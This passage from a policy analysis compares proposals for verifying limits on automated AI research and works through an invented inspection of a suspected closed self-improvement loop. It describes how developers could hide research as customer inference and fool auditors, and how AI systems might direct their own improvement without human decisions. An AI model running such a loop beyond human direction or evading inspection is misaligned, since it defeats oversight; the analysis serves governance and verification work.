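The Institute for Progress does not propose any restrictions yet. Under its plan, described earlier, a company would shift compute and staff only after crossing an agreed threshold for dangerous automated research. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write the guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators.

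They offer several thresholds as illustrations:

- models improve faster than a set rate from one version to the next;
- an AI system invents an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption;
- an AI system designs and makes an effective biological weapon using commercially available equipment that costs less than a set amount;
- incidents caused by misaligned AI do more than a set amount of harm within a given period.

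None of these requires an inspector to establish who did the research. A regulator could measure the rate of improvement with capability tests, for example, and the result would be the same even if people had made all the discoveries. However, the guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and checking compliance would require records of who decided what.

Once a company has crossed a threshold, somebody would have to decide which jobs were risky research and which served customers, made AI safer or helped society withstand its effects. Fist and colleagues oppose legally requiring companies to disclose the figures most relevant to this decision, such as the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. They would let companies publish these figures voluntarily, so a regulator might not have the information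 it needs to decide.

The same report proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements and try to break them without being caught. Some of the suggested rules, such as allowing inference but not pre-training, are fairly easy to state in technical terms. The hardest would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make a model better aligned, and a trusted AI auditor would have to approve each run. Fist and colleagues say this rule "may be impossible to verify in principle."

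Suppose a developer trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully. The training could make the model safer and also make it a better research agent. The code, scores and weight changes would be identical whichever result the developer wanted. An auditor could read the developer's plans, but a developer expecting an audit would write them with the auditor in mind. A rule about what the training contains, such as a list of permitted tasks and scoring programs, would be much easier to check than a rule about the developer's intent.

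| Proposal | Main restriction | Must inspectors identify self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | All training above 10^24 operations, and some research | No, but they must identify new methods and forbidden research |
| Plan A | A pause on training, then slower development in public | Not in advance; governments can judge from the published research |
| Institute for Progress | The riskiest automated research, after a company crosses a threshold | Often not to detect a crossing, but usually when moving compute afterwards |

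Two narrower measures could be introduced sooner. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of compute that a company uses for research to make its models more capable. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute on this research and 19 per cent on serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be long enough unless a stronger agreement followed. The cap covers all research on capabilities, so it would apply to both a hyperparameter search and a self-improving loop.

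The other measure is a deployment lag, a waiting period before a new model may do AI research. It targets recursion more directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (November 2026), elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over time.

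### Objections to the proposals

A secret project could defeat any of these plans. Lifland argues that even a rule about safeguards needs a verified account of a company's compute, since the company could otherwise switch the safeguards off on hidden machines. Critics of MIRI's plan ask why governments should hunt for old chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips.

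Keeping the monitored chips carries a risk, because a country that abandoned the treaty could quickly start a forbidden run. If the chip industry had been dismantled instead, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. MIRI accepts the shorter warning time so that people can keep using current AI.

Tom Davidson of Forethought raises a similar objection to Plan A, which he says would build up "dry tinder", a large stock of computers that could switch to AI research if the deal broke down. In *Plan A*'s list of topics for further work, Larsen (2026) suggests a version that would restrict compute more and algorithms less, which he says would also be easier to enforce. How much this would help depends on how strongly research relies on compute. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5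 to 8. He also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain about them.

The Institute for Progress would have US intelligence agencies look for undeclared foreign data centres, which is realistic only for large sites.

Abuse of power is a more serious objection to MIRI's treaty than to the other plans because the treaty would have governments track researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse this monitoring, but they argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, since anyone who doubts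 that would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

Fist and colleagues instead require that their policies not create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Larsen's list of unsolved problems for Plan A includes how to design a regulator that industry can't capture.

All three plans would give up some benefits of faster progress, such as new medicines. MIRI would keep existing models available and allow specialised ones, but it accepts the loss of more capable general systems. The Institute for Progress's plan would give up the least, because AI could still improve much faster than it does now, and the compute taken from research would serve more customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said that people have to avoid the risks if they want the growth.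 Semafor's columnist agreed that current AI could support years of economic growth without further advances. He was less convinced by the politics, and compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest.

Finally, people have to interpret the evidence. MIRI chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and these stricter limits leave less to judgement later. Plan A leaves much more to discussion. In some of the possible failures it describes, the monitoring works, but officials defer to the companies or approve a risky system because they want it to succeed. Publishing the research would at least let outsiders challenge such a decision. The Institute for Progress suggests AI inspectors for some of the work, though Fist and colleagues expect a continuing contest between the inspectors and developers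 who try to fool them. They recommend using several methods and checking that the results agree.

### Comparing inference with sales

Some rules would give a company a reason to disguise research as customer service. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for external inference (inference for customers). A company could appear to comply by running research agents on servers declared as customer service, and inference-only checks would not detect this.

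Sales records offer a partial check. Suppose that customers buy 8.4 trillion tokens of output a day and that one accelerator can generate 10 million tokens an hour. Serving those customers takes

8.4 trillion / (10 million × 24) = 35,000 accelerators.

If the company says that 70,000 accelerators are serving customers, its sales explain only half of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. If each accelerator generated only 5 million tokens an hour, perhaps because customers sent long documents, the same sales would account for all 70,000. Inspectors should therefore measure the speed on the company's own servers with a realistic mix of requests. They should also ask a sample of customers to confirm their usage, since a company could inflate its token counts to hide the gap.

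Revenue is a poorer guide than tokens because discounts and subscriptions change the price, and because some sales go through other companies. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its stock-market filing doesn't break that revenue down by marketplace. An inspector who had figures only for a company's direct sales could easily find a large gap with an innocent cause.

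### A worked case

In this invented case, an operator owns a site with 100,000 accelerators and declares that 70,000 of them serve customers. Its sales account for only half of that declared use, so 35,000 accelerators are unexplained. On the 30,000 that were not declared as serving customers, inspectors find a cycle that repeats every few weeks. Many small jobs are followed by one large run, and then a new model starts working on the same machines.

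The inspectors want to know whether the operator is running a closed self-improvement loop, in which AI systems choose the experiments, build a better model and pass the next round to it without people making the decisions. Before considering the two signs, they put the probability of a loop at 5 per cent. They judge the sales gap to be four times as likely at an operator with a loop as at one without, and the cycle of jobs five times as likely.

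Bayes' rule combines these judgements. A probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the two signs are independent, the inspectors multiply the odds by both ratios:

(1/19) × 4 × 5 = 20/19, or a probability of 20/39 ≈ 51 per cent.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 operators have a loop, and that the sales gap appears at 80 per cent of those 50 and 20 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the cycle appears at 50 per cent of the operators with a loop and 10 per cent of the others. Both signs would then appear at 20 operators with a loop (50 × 0.8 × 0.5) and 19 without one (950 × 0.2 × 0.1). An inspector who picked one of these 39 would be almost as likely to find no loop as to find one.

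But the signs may have a common cause. A company that releases a new product every month would test many small variants, train the final model and then offer free trials, which use inference but bring in no sales. If a product launch explains both signs, inspectors who have already found the cycle learn nothing more from the sales gap. They should count only the stronger sign:

(1/19) × 5 = 5/19, or a probability of 5/24 ≈ 21 per cent.

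So the same observations give a probability of 51 or 21 per cent, depending on an assumption that the inspectors can't check from the compute records. The choice of prior changes the probability even more.

| Prior probability of a loop | If the signs are independent | If only the stronger sign counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 17 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 51 per cent | 21 per cent |
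| 20 per cent | 83 per cent | 56 per cent |

Nobody has measured the ratios of four and five for real data centres, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the prior. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. Even a 21 per cent probability would justify an inspection, which is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a real loop, but it would not justify a penalty, because about four out of five such operators would be innocent.

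### Checking the innocent explanations

The inspectors' next task is to find out which of the ordinary explanations are true.

| Explanation | What it would explain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partners sell the model | Sales gap | The partners' own records of tokens served |
| Many customers use free trials or flat-rate subscriptions | Sales gap | Account logs, compared with internet traffic |
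| The estimated speed per accelerator is too high | Sales gap | A supervised test on the operator's servers |
| Spare machines were counted as busy | Sales gap | Power readings from the inspectors' own meters |
| Staff use AI agents for ordinary work | Sales gap | Internal accounts and a sample of transcripts |
| Reinforcement learning was declared as customer inference | Both | Network records of new weights, and reruns of sampled jobs |
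| The company releases products on a regular schedule | Both | Launch plans and interviews with product staff |
| A conventional program is searching for better settings | The small jobs | The search program's code and job history |
| Customers are training their own models | The cycle of jobs | Contracts, confirmed with the customers |

Some of these would still be violations. For example, an operator that declared reinforcement learning as customer inference would have made a false statement, even if people directed all the training.

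The easiest checks should come first. Suppose that partners' records account for 14,000 of the missing 35,000 accelerators, and free and flat-rate users for another 9,000. Power readings show that 3,000 are spare machines, and network records show that 6,000 are generating answers for reinforcement learning, which leaves 3,000 unexplained. The sales gap has shrunk by more than 90 per cent and is no longer much evidence of a loop, so 21 per cent is now the better estimate. But 3,000 accelerators are enough for more than 90 campaigns the size of Athanor.

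The operator's job log would be the best guide to what those 3,000 accelerators are doing, if it recorded the links between models and jobs that Dean and Larsen propose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on verification, predicts that totals such as the share of compute used for training would not be enough to rule out covert development. If the log showed that agents on the 3,000 accelerators had launched most of the small jobs, the inspectors would know that the research was heavily automated, but not yet whether people were directing it.

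They could then compare the hashes of the newest model and the model that the agents are running. A closed loop requires a match. Suppose that half of all innocent developers would also have a match, because they give their staff the newest model as soon as it is ready. A match is then twice as likely with a loop as without one, so the odds of a loop rise from 5/19 to 10/19, a probability of about 34 per cent. If the hashes differ, the probability falls almost to zero, unless the operator is running other agents somewhere else. The check is therefore more useful for ruling out a loop than for confirming one.

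The inspectors would have to use transcripts and interviews to determine who made the decisions. A random sample of the small jobs could be misleading, since people might have chosen thousands of unimportant experiments while agents chose the few that mattered. It would be better to work backwards from the large run. The inspectors would list the changes that distinguish its training recipe from the previous one, find the experiments behind each change, and ask who proposed them and what the alternatives were. They would interview staff separately, without AI help, and compare the answers with the transcripts.

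If engineers had chosen the main experiments and could explain why, the research would be heavily automated but directed by people. If the reasons were recorded only in the agents' transcripts, and a manager had approved each large run without reading them, a closed loop would be by far the most likely explanation. Capability tests on the last few models would then show whether the loop was producing better models.

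MIRI's treaty would let inspectors skip nearly all of this. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the 30,000 accelerators would pass 10^24 operations in about 23 hours, so a large run lasting a full day would be illegal whoever had designed it. Plan A would make the run a violation during the inference-only period, and after that period the research files would already be public. The Institute for Progress's approach would let the operator continue the cycle while it stayed below the agreed thresholds. If it crossed one, the inspectors would need the logs, transcripts and interviews to decide which jobs should stop.
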